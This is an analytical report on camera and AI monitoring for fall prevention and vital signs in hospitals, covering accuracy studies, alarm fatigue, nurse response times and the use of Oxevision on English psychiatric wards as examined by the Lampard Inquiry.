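LookDeep's evaluation used images from real patients in 11 hospitals, all in one healthcare network across three US states. Its best-known figures, more than 300 patients at high risk of falling and more than 1,000 days of monitoring, refer to a public dataset of the software's own output. The accuracy scores come from two smaller, hand-labelled datasets.

For the first set, professional labellers drew boxes around people, beds and chairs in more than 40,000 single frames. They recorded whether each person was a patient, a member of staff or someone else, whether the patient was in bed, and whether the camera was using infrared. The company kept 10,000 of these frames for testing. For the second set, reviewers watched blurred video summaries of ten patients who had fallen, covering 54 patient-days in three hospitals, and logged when each patient was alone.

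| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | 10,000 frames | F1 0.91 |
| Find people, beds and chairs | 10,000 frames | F1 0.92 |
| Recognise the patient | 10,000 frames | F1 0.98 |
| Decide whether the patient is alone | 10,000 frames | F1 0.92 |
| Follow when the patient is alone over time | 54 patient-days | 82% accuracy |
| Detect a patient crossing the edge of the safety zone | None | Not tested |
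| Detect a bed exit | None | Not tested |
| Detect a fall | None | Not tested |

The tasks at the top of the table are necessary for detecting a fall, but good results on them do not show that the system detects falls. All ten patients in the second set had fallen, yet Gabriel and colleagues used their video only to test whether the software correctly identified when a patient was alone.

In that test, the software was 84% accurate by day and 80% at night, but accuracy varied widely between patient-days. For one patient, it greatly overestimated the time spent alone at night. Software that always answered "alone" would also score well for patients who have few visitors, so the 82% is less impressive than it may seem. However, the company ran this test with an older model, and its latest model detects people more accurately.

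Darkness probably affects the single-frame scores as well. Early versions did much worse on infrared images, though later versions narrowed the gap. Infrared frames made up about 25% of the test set but about 40% of frames in normal use, so the overall score gives too little weight to performance at night. Blurring faces changed the latest model's score by only 0.02.

The company tested on patients monitored in the first week of each month, which is much better than splitting neighbouring frames at random. But it does not report keeping any hospital out of the training data, so the scores may overstate accuracy at a hospital with different rooms, beds or uniforms.

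The 2026 follow-up did test fall detection. The software detected about 73% of 30 confirmed falls, with a positive predictive value of 100%. With so few falls, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The researchers, again current or former LookDeep employees, tested the software on 31 video sequences selected because patients had fallen in them, so it had little opportunity to raise a false alarm. The perfect predictive value therefore does not support their interpretation that the model produces no false fall alarms. Measuring the false alarm rate would require weeks of ordinary monitoring.

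Other results were weaker:

- The software scored 0.53 for identifying the patient's position, averaged across positions so that rare ones counted as much as lying in bed.
- Its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 45 percentage points.
- In a wider set of 91 falls, it had no confident position for the patient in 23 cases when the alarm began.
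- Its timing was wrong by 38 seconds on average and by 22 seconds in the median case. In ten falls that began with the patient leaving the bed, the median time from leaving to falling was 18 seconds.

Gabriel and colleagues also tried to check when the software detected patients leaving a bed or chair, including the boundary crossing that triggers its real-time alerts. None of the falls had complete enough records to do this. The company has therefore published a sensitivity for falls but no accuracy figure for the alerts meant to precede them.

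### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which slightly changes the skin's colour. A camera can record this change, and software finds the pulse from its rhythm. For breathing, software usually measures the small movements of the chest, as *DeepRespNet* explains. Both signals are weak, and a patient turning over changes the picture much more than a heartbeat or a breath does.

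Cameras can look very accurate in short tests. Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting*, tested 111 people in Texas. The cameras obtained a pulse in 83% of measurements and a breathing rate in 94%. When they obtained a reading, it was typically off by less than two beats or breaths a minute. *Seconds Matter* reports nearly 99% accuracy for both pulse and breathing rate, using videos of the face.

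Continuous monitoring of very ill patients produces different results. For *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, Cramer, van Esch and colleagues (2026) filmed 35 patients in Eindhoven for up to 24 hours each and compared every minute of usable video with the bedside monitor.

| | Pulse | Breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time that was usable | 67.4% | 67.5% |
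| Average difference from the monitor, per minute | 2.1 beats too high | 2.4 breaths too low |
| Range expected to contain 95% of differences | −33.6 to +37.7 | −14.3 to +9.5 |
| Close to the monitor | 81.9% within 5 beats | 63.5% within 3 breaths |

Most pulse readings were close, but a few were wrong by more than 30 beats a minute. Errors were more common when the pulse was above 100 or the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so accuracy was lower for some of the patients who most needed monitoring. Substantial movement nearly tripled the odds of a wrong pulse reading and multiplied the odds of a wrong breathing rate by almost eight.

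In the study by Cramer and colleagues, the video missed an abnormal breathing rate in 3.4% of the one-minute readings, and in another 5.9% it confused opposite conditions, such as very slow and very fast breathing. These breathing results do not support their conclusion that the system consistently detected clinically relevant abnormalities.

Bedding also makes breathing harder for cameras to measure. In *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care*, Grafton, Thomson and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 premature babies in Cambridge for about 24 hours each. They used a depth camera because it works in the dark and can detect chest movement through a blanket. When staff or parents weren't handling the baby, the camera gave a valid breathing rate 57.8% of the time. Its average error was 1.4 breaths a minute when the bedside monitor also had valid data. The camera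 gave valid readings 63.6% of the time for uncovered babies and 51.3% for covered ones.

The camera did worst when newborns breathed slowly. Below 25 breaths a minute, its average error rose to 7.6 breaths a minute and it gave valid readings only a quarter of the time. There was little data in this range, though, and the standard monitor, which uses electrodes on the chest, may itself have been wrong. That monitor had valid data only about 58% of the time under similar quality rules. Because the two methods often failed at different times, using both raised coverage to 75%. This supports adding a camera to a contact monitor more strongly than it supports replacing the monitor.

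Grafton and colleagues criticise earlier work for using recordings as short as ten seconds or choosing periods when the patient was still and easy to see. Choices like these probably explain some of the difference between the near-perfect results and the 24-hour ones.

These studies did little to test the effect of skin tone. All 35 patients in Eindhoven had skin in the two lightest of six categories. Darker skin absorbs more light and probably returns a weaker pulse signal, so the errors could be larger. Skin colour should affect depth-based breathing measurements much less, but Grafton and colleagues still want their results confirmed in a more ethnically diverse group. Neither study tested Oxevision, which uses infrared light and monitors patients who are usually less physically ill, so its errors may be larger or smaller.

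### Vision-language models in patients' rooms

A vision-language model is a general AI model that accepts pictures or video and answers questions in words. A developer can describe a fall in a written prompt instead of training a detector on thousands of examples. The model might also work better in an unfamiliar room.

LookDeep tested three versions of Google's Gemini on video of hospital falls. The comparison covers 42 clips in which the event was visible and all three models returned an answer. Of 38 falls, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reported a fall in one of the four clips without one, while the other two models had no false alarms. Four clips are far too few to estimate specificity. The models' estimates of when the fall happened were also inaccurate, with average errors between 106 seconds and 20 minutes.

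Schneider and colleagues tested two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on their accident videos. Without special training, both scored 0.68 for falls, slightly better than a much smaller model trained on staged and computer-generated falls. But they scored only about 0.3 for people already on the ground, compared with 0.42 for the best model trained for the task without real accidents. On one collection of staged falls, they labelled at least 95% of fallen people as lying down. In a hospital, where most patients spend much of the day lying down, this mistake could leave someone on the floor without an alert.

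A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised very few false alarms in tests by Junca and Junca, who founded the company developing the home system. It raised none in 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life in the bedroom, where the conventional detectors had raised many. But it missed five of the nine staged falls that the camera could see, and 31% of falls by laboratory volunteers whose recordings were not used to develop the prompt.

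Much of this came from a one-sentence instruction in the prompt not to count a person going out of view as a fall. The developers had added it because of the camera behind the bed. Without it, the model detected all nine visible falls in the bedroom and 83% of the laboratory falls, but it also reported falls for two people who had lain down on purpose. The wording of a prompt can therefore change sensitivity as much as an alarm threshold does, and an instruction that suits one room may cause missed falls in another.

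When the researchers sent the model the same requests about 1,001 laboratory clips twice, 41 verdicts changed, nearly all on clips of staged falls. The model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor, because the prompt asked only about the moment of collapse. The median response time for clips from the home was 21 seconds, and one in ten responses took more than 74 seconds.

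These models can also describe things that did not happen. *Logi-PAR* (2026), which proposes a rule-based way to recognise patients' activities, cites invented patient actions as a serious obstacle to using such models in clinical care. A false description in a patient's notes could mislead staff long after they would have forgotten a false alert.

Updating the model can make a working system less sensitive, even though newer versions may do better overall. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, 3.7 Flash 80% and 3.8 Flash 69%. A hospital whose supplier switches to a new version would need to repeat its tests, even if nothing on the ward had changed.

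## False alarms, alarm fatigue and the time left to respond

Nurses cannot interrupt other work for every alert, and if most alerts are false, they may start to answer them slowly. Even a correct alert is useless if it comes too late for anyone to reach the bed.

### Why most fall alerts would be false

An invented example shows how much the share of false alerts depends on how often the event happens. A full 30-bed ward has 1 fall per 1,000 patient-days, or 0.03 falls a day. Its software detects 95% of events and sends one false alert per bed per day. The table compares two versions of this software, one for falls and one for risky bed exits, which happen twice per bed per day.

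| | Falls | Risky bed exits |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 0.03 | 60 |
| Events detected per day | 0.0285 | 57 |
| False alerts per day | 30 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 1,050 | About 2 in 3 |

Every five weeks, the fall detector would send one correct alert and more than a thousand false ones. For half its alerts to be real, it could send only one false alert per bed every three years. The conventional detectors in Junca and Junca's bedroom test raised more than one false alert a day.

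The bed-exit detector is no more accurate than the fall detector. More of its alerts are real only because bed exits are 2,000 times as common as falls. Bed exits are also a better target because they happen before the harm, but very few end in a fall. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of hospital falls started from the bed. At that proportion, the ward would have one fall from a bed for every 4,400 risky exits, and nurses would receive about 6,800 alerts for each such fall that was preceded by a correct alert. A high share of real alerts therefore shows that patients were getting up, but not that they were about to fall.

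The ward must also choose a threshold, which is how confident the software must be before it sends an alert. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 95% to 99% but triples the number of false alerts. The software would detect 2.4 more exits a day and send 60 more false alerts, or 25 for each extra exit detected. The total would rise from 87 alerts a day to 149. If the extra work delayed nurses' responses, the lower threshold could prevent fewer falls than the higher one.

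Ocuvera's engineers have had to make this trade-off. They used to accept a software change only if it improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value, and they argued over changes that improved one and worsened the other. They now use a single score that combines sensitivity with the number of alerts per day and gives sensitivity much more weight. The weighting is partly a judgement about how nurses should spend their time, although the alert threshold is configurable.

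The company also found that its choice of test video had made its alerts look more reliable than they were. Most test clips showed bed exits, so nearly all the alerts were correct. When the engineers weighted the clips to represent ordinary monitoring, fewer than half of the alerts were correct.

### How nurses respond to frequent alarms

Alarm fatigue means staff respond slowly or not at all because they have heard so many false or unimportant alarms. Most research on it concerns monitors attached to patients. In adult intensive care, devices raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% need no action, according to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*.

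Researchers in Philadelphia used video to time nurses' responses in a children's hospital. Monitors attached to 100 children raised 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). For the alarms that needed action, the average was under one minute, as the hospital reports in Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

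Nurses in this study did not respond more slowly after hearing many unimportant alarms in the previous two hours. Other circumstances mattered more:

- They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the same patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes if they had not.
- Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes.
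- Responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift.

The researchers suggest that nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem and use that estimate to decide how fast to respond. A slow response can therefore be a reasonable choice by a busy nurse. Bed-exit alerts may be harder to judge this way because steady and unsteady patients can trigger the same message.

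Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff responded slightly more slowly as alarms increased. Monitors in three Swedish emergency departments raised 396,011 alarms in two months, or between 10 and 18 per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical, such as a loose electrode. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. The median for less severe alarms rose by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour, and the median for the most severe alarms rose by one second for every 128.

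At that rate, 48 additional alarms an hour would delay the response to a less severe alarm by about ten seconds. That delay rarely matters for a mildly fast pulse, but it could be a large part of the time available before a fall. The cause of the delay is uncertain, because hours with more alarms probably also had more patients and more work.

Nurses' accounts suggest a bigger problem than the timing studies do. In one survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The findings are compatible, since nurses may silence many trivial alarms and still hurry to the severe ones. A hospital should therefore measure how quickly staff answer each type of camera alert, because an average across all alarms could hide a dangerous delay.

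### What trials of bed alarms suggest about cameras

Bed alarms resemble fall-prevention cameras more closely than heart monitors do, because staff must reach the patient within seconds. In 2012, Ronald Shorr and colleagues published a cluster-randomised trial of bed alarms that covered 27,672 patients in 16 nursing units of an urban hospital over 18 months. Staff on the intervention units received training and technical support to increase their use of the alarms. Staff on the other units could still use them but were not encouraged to.

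Alarm use rose to 64 days per 1,000 patient-days on the intervention units, compared with about 2 on the others. The change in fall rates did not differ significantly between the two groups (estimated ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53). The trial also found no effect on injuries or how many patients staff physically restrained.

Shorr's team attributed the result to alarm fatigue, and Shorr compared bed alarms to car alarms that people no longer notice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms*. But the trial measured falls, injuries and restraint use, not response times, so fatigue is only one possible explanation. The alarms may also have sounded too late. A pressure pad typically reacts once the patient's weight has left it, so even an attentive nurse has little time to respond.

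Brusco, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mobilisation alarm triggers, response times and utilisation*, measured false alarms and response times in Melbourne hospitals. Of 144 observations, 74 were false alarms and 67 were real. When no staff were already present, the average response time was 65 seconds.

The 2012 trial also does not rule out a modest benefit. Even on the intervention units, patients used alarms on only about 6% of patient-days. If those patients would otherwise have had 20% of the falls, and the alarms prevented half of those falls, the ward's fall rate would drop by only 10%, which is within the trial's margin of error.

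Later trials make a large benefit unlikely, though. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 comparisons from 11 randomised studies. The fall rate with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04). The rate of falls with injury was the same with or without alarms.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, removed alarms from 18 Melbourne wards that used them often. Given the alarms' cost and disturbance, the hospitals had agreed beforehand to accept up to 2 additional falls per 1,000 patient-days. Reducing alarm use narrowly met this standard, but eliminating alarms did not, because the results could not rule out an increase of up to 3.68 falls. Patients on the wards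 that eliminated alarms reported less disturbed sleep.

All 18 wards used pressure sensors. A camera can alert staff earlier, when the patient starts to move, and can show them the room. It can also send the alert silently to a nurse's phone, which spares other patients the noise. Pu and colleagues accept that imaging systems might produce different results, particularly if staff reach patients sooner without more false alarms. The bed-alarm trials show that adding alerts is not enough to reduce falls, but they are not evidence that cameras fail.

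Trials of cameras themselves could settle this, but there are very few. Of the 61 comparisons that Haines and colleagues collected, 23 involved video, and only one of those was randomised.

### Alert volumes and response times with cameras

Ocuvera's depth cameras sent nurses 4,190 alerts during the intervention stage of its hospital studies. One or two nurses reviewed the video for each alert. An alert counted as correct if one nurse thought the patient's behaviour warranted a check, even if a second disagreed. By this generous standard, 59.4% of alerts were correct. Brown Kramer and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, report that the figure exceeded 70% in later installations.

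Danial and colleagues report 1,439 alerts from the camera system in the Malaysian stroke unit, and an accuracy of 95.34%. Staff arrived a median of 21 seconds after an alert, much faster than in Melbourne. A quarter of responses took 4 seconds or less, so staff were probably often close to the bed already.

Several features of the study make such speed hard to reproduce. The unit had six beds, and 30 of the year's 737 patients took part, so staff received about four alerts a day on average. They also knew the system was timing them. When they reached the bed, it recognised their uniforms, dismissed the alert and recorded the response time.

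*Revolutionizing Patient Surveillance in Assisted Living Facilities*, by Sun and Burke, reports far more frequent alerts in a 90-day study of three American facilities. Assisted-living facilities usually have fewer nurses than hospitals and less acutely ill residents. The camera system, AUGi, sent an average of 134 notifications per site per day. Staff took 5.76 minutes to respond on average, but only 1.7 minutes for falls.

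The difference suggests that staff prioritized the alerts they considered most serious, as the nurses in Philadelphia did. It also means the average response to other alerts would be too slow to stop most people from getting out of bed. Sun and Burke counted 931 "timely interventions" within three minutes, compared with about 37,000 notifications. If the count covers all notifications, only 2.5% led to one.

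Burke worked for the company that makes AUGi. The paper reports that falls decreased by 64.7% at two sites, but its own counts show a 35% drop, from 51 to 33. The alert volumes come from the system's logs and do not depend on that calculation.

Answering alerts takes time even when staff are quick. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compared a ceiling-mounted radar sensor with a pressure-sensitive floor mat in a Swiss delirium unit. Radar produces no video, but staff must respond to its alerts as they would to a camera's. The radar sent 9.8 bed-exit warnings per patient-day and the mat sent 12.3. After these warnings, nurses spent an average of 28 minutes per patient-day in rooms with radar and 36 minutes in rooms with mats.

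Each warning therefore took about three minutes. At that rate, the 87 bed-exit alerts on the invented 30-bed ward would take more than four hours of nursing time a day. Some of that time would be useful even if the patient was never going to fall, for example if the nurse helped them to the toilet. But nurses would have less time for patients who did not trigger alerts.

### How much warning nurses get

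Lead time is the time between an alert and the harm it is meant to prevent. Health Data Management reports that Deepak Gaddipati, the founder of VirtuSense, estimates that its sensor can detect signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients rise. Emory gives a shorter figure of up to 30 seconds for the same company's system.

Ocuvera reported that its first alert came a median of 28 seconds before the patient left the bed, based on 318 unattended exits by 64 patients. The company counted only patients who started alone and lying down. A patient already sitting on the edge of the bed will probably give less warning.

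Patients may stand or walk for a while before they fall. LookDeep's median time between leaving the bed and falling was 18 seconds. Adding this to Ocuvera's 28 seconds gives a rough lead time of 46 seconds, although the figures come from different patients and systems.

The average response time of 65 seconds in Melbourne is longer than the 46 seconds available. That average probably includes some very slow responses, so many nurses may still arrive in time. The median response in the Malaysian stroke unit would leave 25 seconds to spare. If a nurse takes 15 seconds to notice the alert and look at the picture, 31 seconds remain for walking, enough to cover about 37 metres at 1.2 metres a second. This may be enough on a compact ward, but not if the nurse is in another patient's room and must first make that patient safe.

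VirtuSense's voice message to the patient gives staff more time to respond if the patient waits. Patients with delirium or dementia may not understand or remember the message.

An alert for someone already on the floor gives no lead time to prevent the fall, but it can still reduce harm. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite research suggesting that over 80% of hospital falls may be unwitnessed, and a patient who cannot get up or reach the call bell may lie on the floor until the next visit. The 1.7-minute response to falls in assisted living is therefore evidence of fast rescue, not of prevention.

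In the Malaysian study, a 53-year-old man was sitting on the edge of his bed during visiting hours, with relatives present, when he stood up suddenly and fell. Staff responded within 29 seconds, and he recovered without severe injury. The alert brought help quickly but did not prevent the fall. A study that counted only falls would miss this benefit, and readers could mistake it for prevention if the study reported only response times.

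### The chance of preventing a fall

To prevent a fall, a camera system has to succeed at every step from coverage to help at the bedside:

Share of falls prevented = coverage × detection before the fall × arrival within the lead time × successful help

Coverage is the share of falls that would happen where the system can give a warning. Lee and colleagues report that AI-PAM did not cover the ward's single rooms. In the Swiss delirium unit, 20 of 49 falls happened outside the area where the bed-exit systems could help, including five in bathrooms and five in corridors. A perfect bed-exit system could therefore have prevented at most 59% of the falls there.

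Each of the other percentages applies only to the falls that remain after the step before it. The table uses assumed values:

| | Coverage | Detection before the fall | Arrival in time | Successful help | Falls prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 22% |
| More accurate software | 60% | 99% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| Faster arrival | 60% | 90% | 75% | 80% | 32% |
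| Lower threshold, with more alerts and slower responses | 60% | 97% | 40% | 80% | 19% |

Making the software almost perfect prevents few additional falls, because nurses still arrive too late half the time. Getting nurses to the patient faster prevents many more. Lowering the alert threshold increases detection but prevents fewer falls, because the extra alerts slow nurses down.

With the starting values, camera monitoring would prevent between two and three of the 11 falls a year on the invented 30-bed ward. If nurses answered 87 alerts a day at three minutes each, they would spend about 670 hours on alerts for each fall prevented. This figure ignores any other good they did during those visits, but it suggests why a hospital should count nursing time as well as falls.

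A nurse who arrives as a patient's legs give way may only be able to lower the patient gently to the floor, which hospitals record as an assisted fall. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite evidence that injury is twice as likely when nobody assists. A camera system could therefore reduce injuries without reducing total falls by the same proportion.

### Virtual sitters between the software and the nurse

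A virtual sitter can check each alert before it reaches a nurse. Suppose the sitter dismisses 27 of the invented ward's 30 false bed-exit alerts and persuades 20 of the 57 patients who are really getting up to stay in bed. Nurses would receive 40 calls a day instead of 87, and 37 of the 40 would be real.

If the sitter spends 20 seconds checking the picture, speaking to the patient and contacting the nurse, the nurse has 26 of the estimated 46 seconds left to respond. Having the system call the nurse while the sitter speaks to the patient would save some of that time, but nurses would then receive more calls for patients who had already settled.

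Communication between observers and nurses can also fail. Brown Kramer and colleagues list problems that earlier studies found with central video monitoring, including tired observers, delays in passing on information, and ineffective communication with nurses. For example, an observer might call a nurse who is on a break, or fail to mention that the patient has already ignored two reminders. Ocuvera sells a system that alerts nurses directly, so it has an interest in stressing these weaknesses. Its list does not show how often they occur.

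According to *Five Key Takeaways on Video-Based Patient Monitoring for Preventing Falls*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, some systems can send alerts to nurses' mobile phones or sound an alarm. This is faster than a phone call from a sitter, but an alarm gives the nurse less information than a person can. Nurses who do not know whether a sitter has checked an alert may treat it like any other alarm.

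### Remedies that hospitals have tried

#### Different thresholds for different patients

The Malaysian system uses four risk categories. It alerts staff when a high-risk patient sits up, tries to leave the bed or moves away from it. For low-risk patients, it mainly sends alerts for falls or long absences from bed at night. This avoids alerts when patients who can walk safely get up, but it relies on staff putting each patient in the right category. The one patient who fell during the study had a moderate risk rating.

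Better evidence exists for adjusting the limits on conventional monitors. In one American study, widening the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% reduced alarms that needed no action by 43% without compromising patient safety, according to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*. A similar adjustment could reduce false alerts from cameras, but requiring stronger evidence before a bed-exit alert may also delay it.

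Hospitals can also monitor fewer patients. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* cites a study of 57 American hospitals in which 36% of patients had fall alarms, and alarm use depended more on a unit's customs than on patients' risk factors. Removing an alarm can feel riskier than adding one. A doctor in one of the Swedish emergency departments told Johansson and colleagues that starting monitoring was easy, but stopping it took a more active decision. A daily review of which patients still need bed-exit alerts would make that decision routine.

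#### Waiting before sending an alert

Many monitor alarms stop without treatment. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds would have eliminated most of them, although some short drops in oxygen may matter.

The same delay would make a bed-exit alert almost useless, because it would use up all of Ocuvera's 28-second median warning. Delays are better suited to slow events, such as a patient staying in the toilet for a long time. For bed exits, the software could require the movement to continue for a second or two before sending an alert, which would remove some brief errors and use up less of the warning time.

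#### Escalation and sorting

Harerimana and Mchunu report that the AvaSure virtual sitter systems include an escalation rule, which calls a second person if the first does not respond. Such a rule addresses a problem that staff described in the Swedish interviews. Nearly everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one doctor said staff sometimes ignored them because they assumed someone else would act.

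The rule for calling a second nurse must be fast, because a 30-second wait would leave only 16 of the estimated 46 seconds. Naming the nearest available nurse from the start would probably help more, but the system would need data on where the nurses are and what they are doing.

Another approach is to help nurses decide which alarm to answer first. Researchers tested a smartwatch for this purpose in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*. The median response time to alarms that needed action was 8.1 minutes without the watch and 3.3 minutes with it. Nurses achieved this with about the same number of patient visits. Both times are far too long to stop a fall, so the result supports prioritizing alarms in general more than using it to prevent falls.

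#### Checking the video

Nurses with Ocuvera's app can look at the video first, which may save a trip to the room. The assisted-living staff used remote views an average of nearly eight times per resident per day.

Hospitals used Ocuvera's video in different ways. At nine sites, nurses appear to have gone to patients before they left the bed, and unattended exits fell from 0.84 to 0.09 a day. At five others, nurses appear to have watched patients get up alone, and unattended exits rose from 0.43 to 3.18 a day. Brown Kramer and colleagues suggest that these five hospitals were helping lower-risk patients to move more. But 89% of the patients there were at high risk of falling, so this explanation is doubtful for most of them.

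Watching can be reasonable if the patient walks safely and benefits from the exercise. But it uses up lead time, and a nurse who waits to see whether the patient is steady may be too far away to help if the patient stumbles. Hospitals therefore need to tell nurses which patients they may watch and which they must go to immediately.

The Malaysian system automatically cancels an alert when it recognises a uniform beside the bed, so nurses don't have to press a button. But it could cancel a correct alert if it mistakes a visitor's clothing for a uniform, or if a nurse is there to help a different patient. A safer rule would require staff to confirm alerts for the highest-risk patients, which would take a few seconds each time.

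Only 20% of the studies in *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a 2026 review, covered automated video systems, and all of those studies were small pilots. Hospitals that adopt these remedies will therefore have to measure the results themselves. The most useful figure is the share of bed-exit alerts where someone reached the patient before the patient stood up, recorded separately for days and nights.

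## Cameras in place of in-person checks on psychiatric wards

Oxevision can show that a patient behind a closed bedroom door is breathing, which staff would otherwise have to go and check. Hospitals are supposed to use it in addition to in-person checks. If staff use it instead, the patient loses the parts of a visit that a camera cannot provide. About half of England's mental health trusts have used the system, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

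### What an observation round is for

Staff on psychiatric wards check each patient at intervals that depend on the patient's risk, such as every hour or every 15 minutes. A patient at very high risk may have a staff member with them all the time, which is called one-to-one observation. The Oxevision camera system can do part of an in-person check.

| Purpose | What a nurse can do in the room | What Oxevision can do |
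|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the patient is alive | Watch for breathing and wake the patient if in doubt | Measure pulse and breathing when conditions allow |
| Find the patient | See who is in the room | Show the room's status, such as "in bed" |
| Judge the risk | Notice an injury, a dangerous object or a change in mood | Alert staff to a few patterns of activity |
| Talk | Listen, reassure and ask about suicidal thoughts | Nothing |
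| Respond to an emergency | Start first aid and call for help | Send an alert |

Oxevision is most useful for confirming that a sleeping patient is alive, but even this use has limits. The statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou reviewed 45 papers on the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex. They found its pulse and breathing measurements could match those of ward staff under specific conditions, such as when the patient kept still. Tattoos could interfere with the measurements, and the studies had tested only a limited range of skin tones.

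Staff also learn little about a patient's risk from an accurate reading. Someone lying awake and planning to harm themselves may have a normal pulse and normal breathing. A nurse might learn about the plan by asking, particularly if the patient already trusts them. Jill Archibald, a consultant mental health nurse who advised the Inquiry, said observations were most effective when they remained "human, relational, and patient-centred". She believed they could save lives, depending on their quality and the nurse's relationship with the patient.

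Many in-person checks fall short of this. Louise Borton, who worked for the Essex trust EPUT, told the Inquiry that observation used to be about keeping people alive, and that staff began paying more attention to engaging with patients only in about 2023. A camera reading may be as informative as a nurse's glance through a door window, but replacing the visit with a camera would remove the chance to improve it.

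### How a support becomes a substitute

The most direct form of substitution is recording a camera reading as a completed check. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, told the Lampard Inquiry that she used Oxevision to carry out level 2 (intermittent) observations, including those she was required to make on a patient named Adam Steel. Her only training came from another healthcare assistant, and she did not recall receiving the trust's written procedure. One person's testimony can't show how common this was, but it shows how staff could replace visits without knowing they were breaking a rule.

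Lack of time adds to the temptation, because taking a reading from a screen saves walking to the patient's room. Brian O'Donnell, another member of EPUT's staff, said it was sometimes impossible to check every patient as often as required. If 12 patients each need a check every 15 minutes, a nurse working alone has 75 seconds per patient, including walking between rooms and writing the record.

Staff may also start to assume that a patient is safe because the system has not sent an alert. This is dangerous because the system can miss emergencies. Suppose, for example, that the cameras detect 80% of emergencies and staff arrive one minute after each alert. Nobody would know about the other 20% until the next in-person check.

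| Arrangement | Average time until staff arrive | Share of patients waiting more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 15 minutes, no cameras | 7.5 minutes | 0% |
| Checks every 15 minutes, with cameras | 2.3 minutes | 0% |
| Hourly checks, with cameras | 6.8 minutes | 15% |
| Hourly checks, with staff ignoring half the alerts | 18.4 minutes | 45% |

Adding cameras to the existing checks helps a lot. If the ward uses them to justify hourly checks, 15% of patients in an emergency would wait more than a quarter of an hour, when previously none did. A manager who looked only at the average wait would think the change was safe, because the average is still slightly better than with no cameras. If staff also begin to ignore alerts, the ward does much worse than it did without cameras.

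Dawn Low, who worked shifts on an Essex ward, testified that the noise from alerts was constant and that she thought staff were ignoring it. She had worked there several times before she learned what Oxevision was. This resembles the alarm fatigue that nurses report in general hospitals, but some staff may ignore alerts because they have never been taught what they mean.

A written limit on the system's use may not be enough. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, in the north of England, intended Oxevision for vital signs and alerts at night. The trust learned from monthly reports from 2024 that staff were also using it during the day, which it could not have seen from its written policy alone. The trust's witness, Elspeth Devanney, said that daytime use would not happen now.

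Some staff who had used Oxevision supported it. Chloe Cawston of EPUT said it was good for monitoring physical health and sleep, though she agreed it should not replace in-person checks. O'Donnell also appeared to favour at least some use of it. Zoe Bunting, who said staff had received no training before the pilot, thought the benefits were minimal and the system intrusive. The one clear benefit she saw was that it gave staff less opportunity to fill in observation records afterwards.

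An automatic time stamp makes it harder to invent a check, which matters because bereaved families told the Inquiry about falsified records and Borton knew of concerns that staff were recording observations late. But the time stamp proves only that someone took a reading, and a trust that judged its staff by time stamps could end up rewarding them for staying in the office.

In Archibald's experience, Oxevision had not saved time. For it to work, she said, a ward almost had to assign someone to carry the portable device and respond to its alerts, which added work. It did let staff know what was happening in bedrooms when they were not there. She recommended national standards for the minimum response to an alert, and face-to-face training with a test of competence. Both would address failures that the Essex staff described, but a hospital would still need enough people to answer alerts and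 continue the rounds.

### Deaths in monitored rooms

Families and their lawyers have linked Oxevision to individual deaths. Sophie Alderman, who was 27 and had a history of serious mental illness, died by suicide at Rochford Hospital in Essex in August 2022 while under Oxevision monitoring. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the Inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and contributed to her daughter's paranoia. In a statement quoted by Hits Radio, Smith also said the alert function had failed to protect her daughter.

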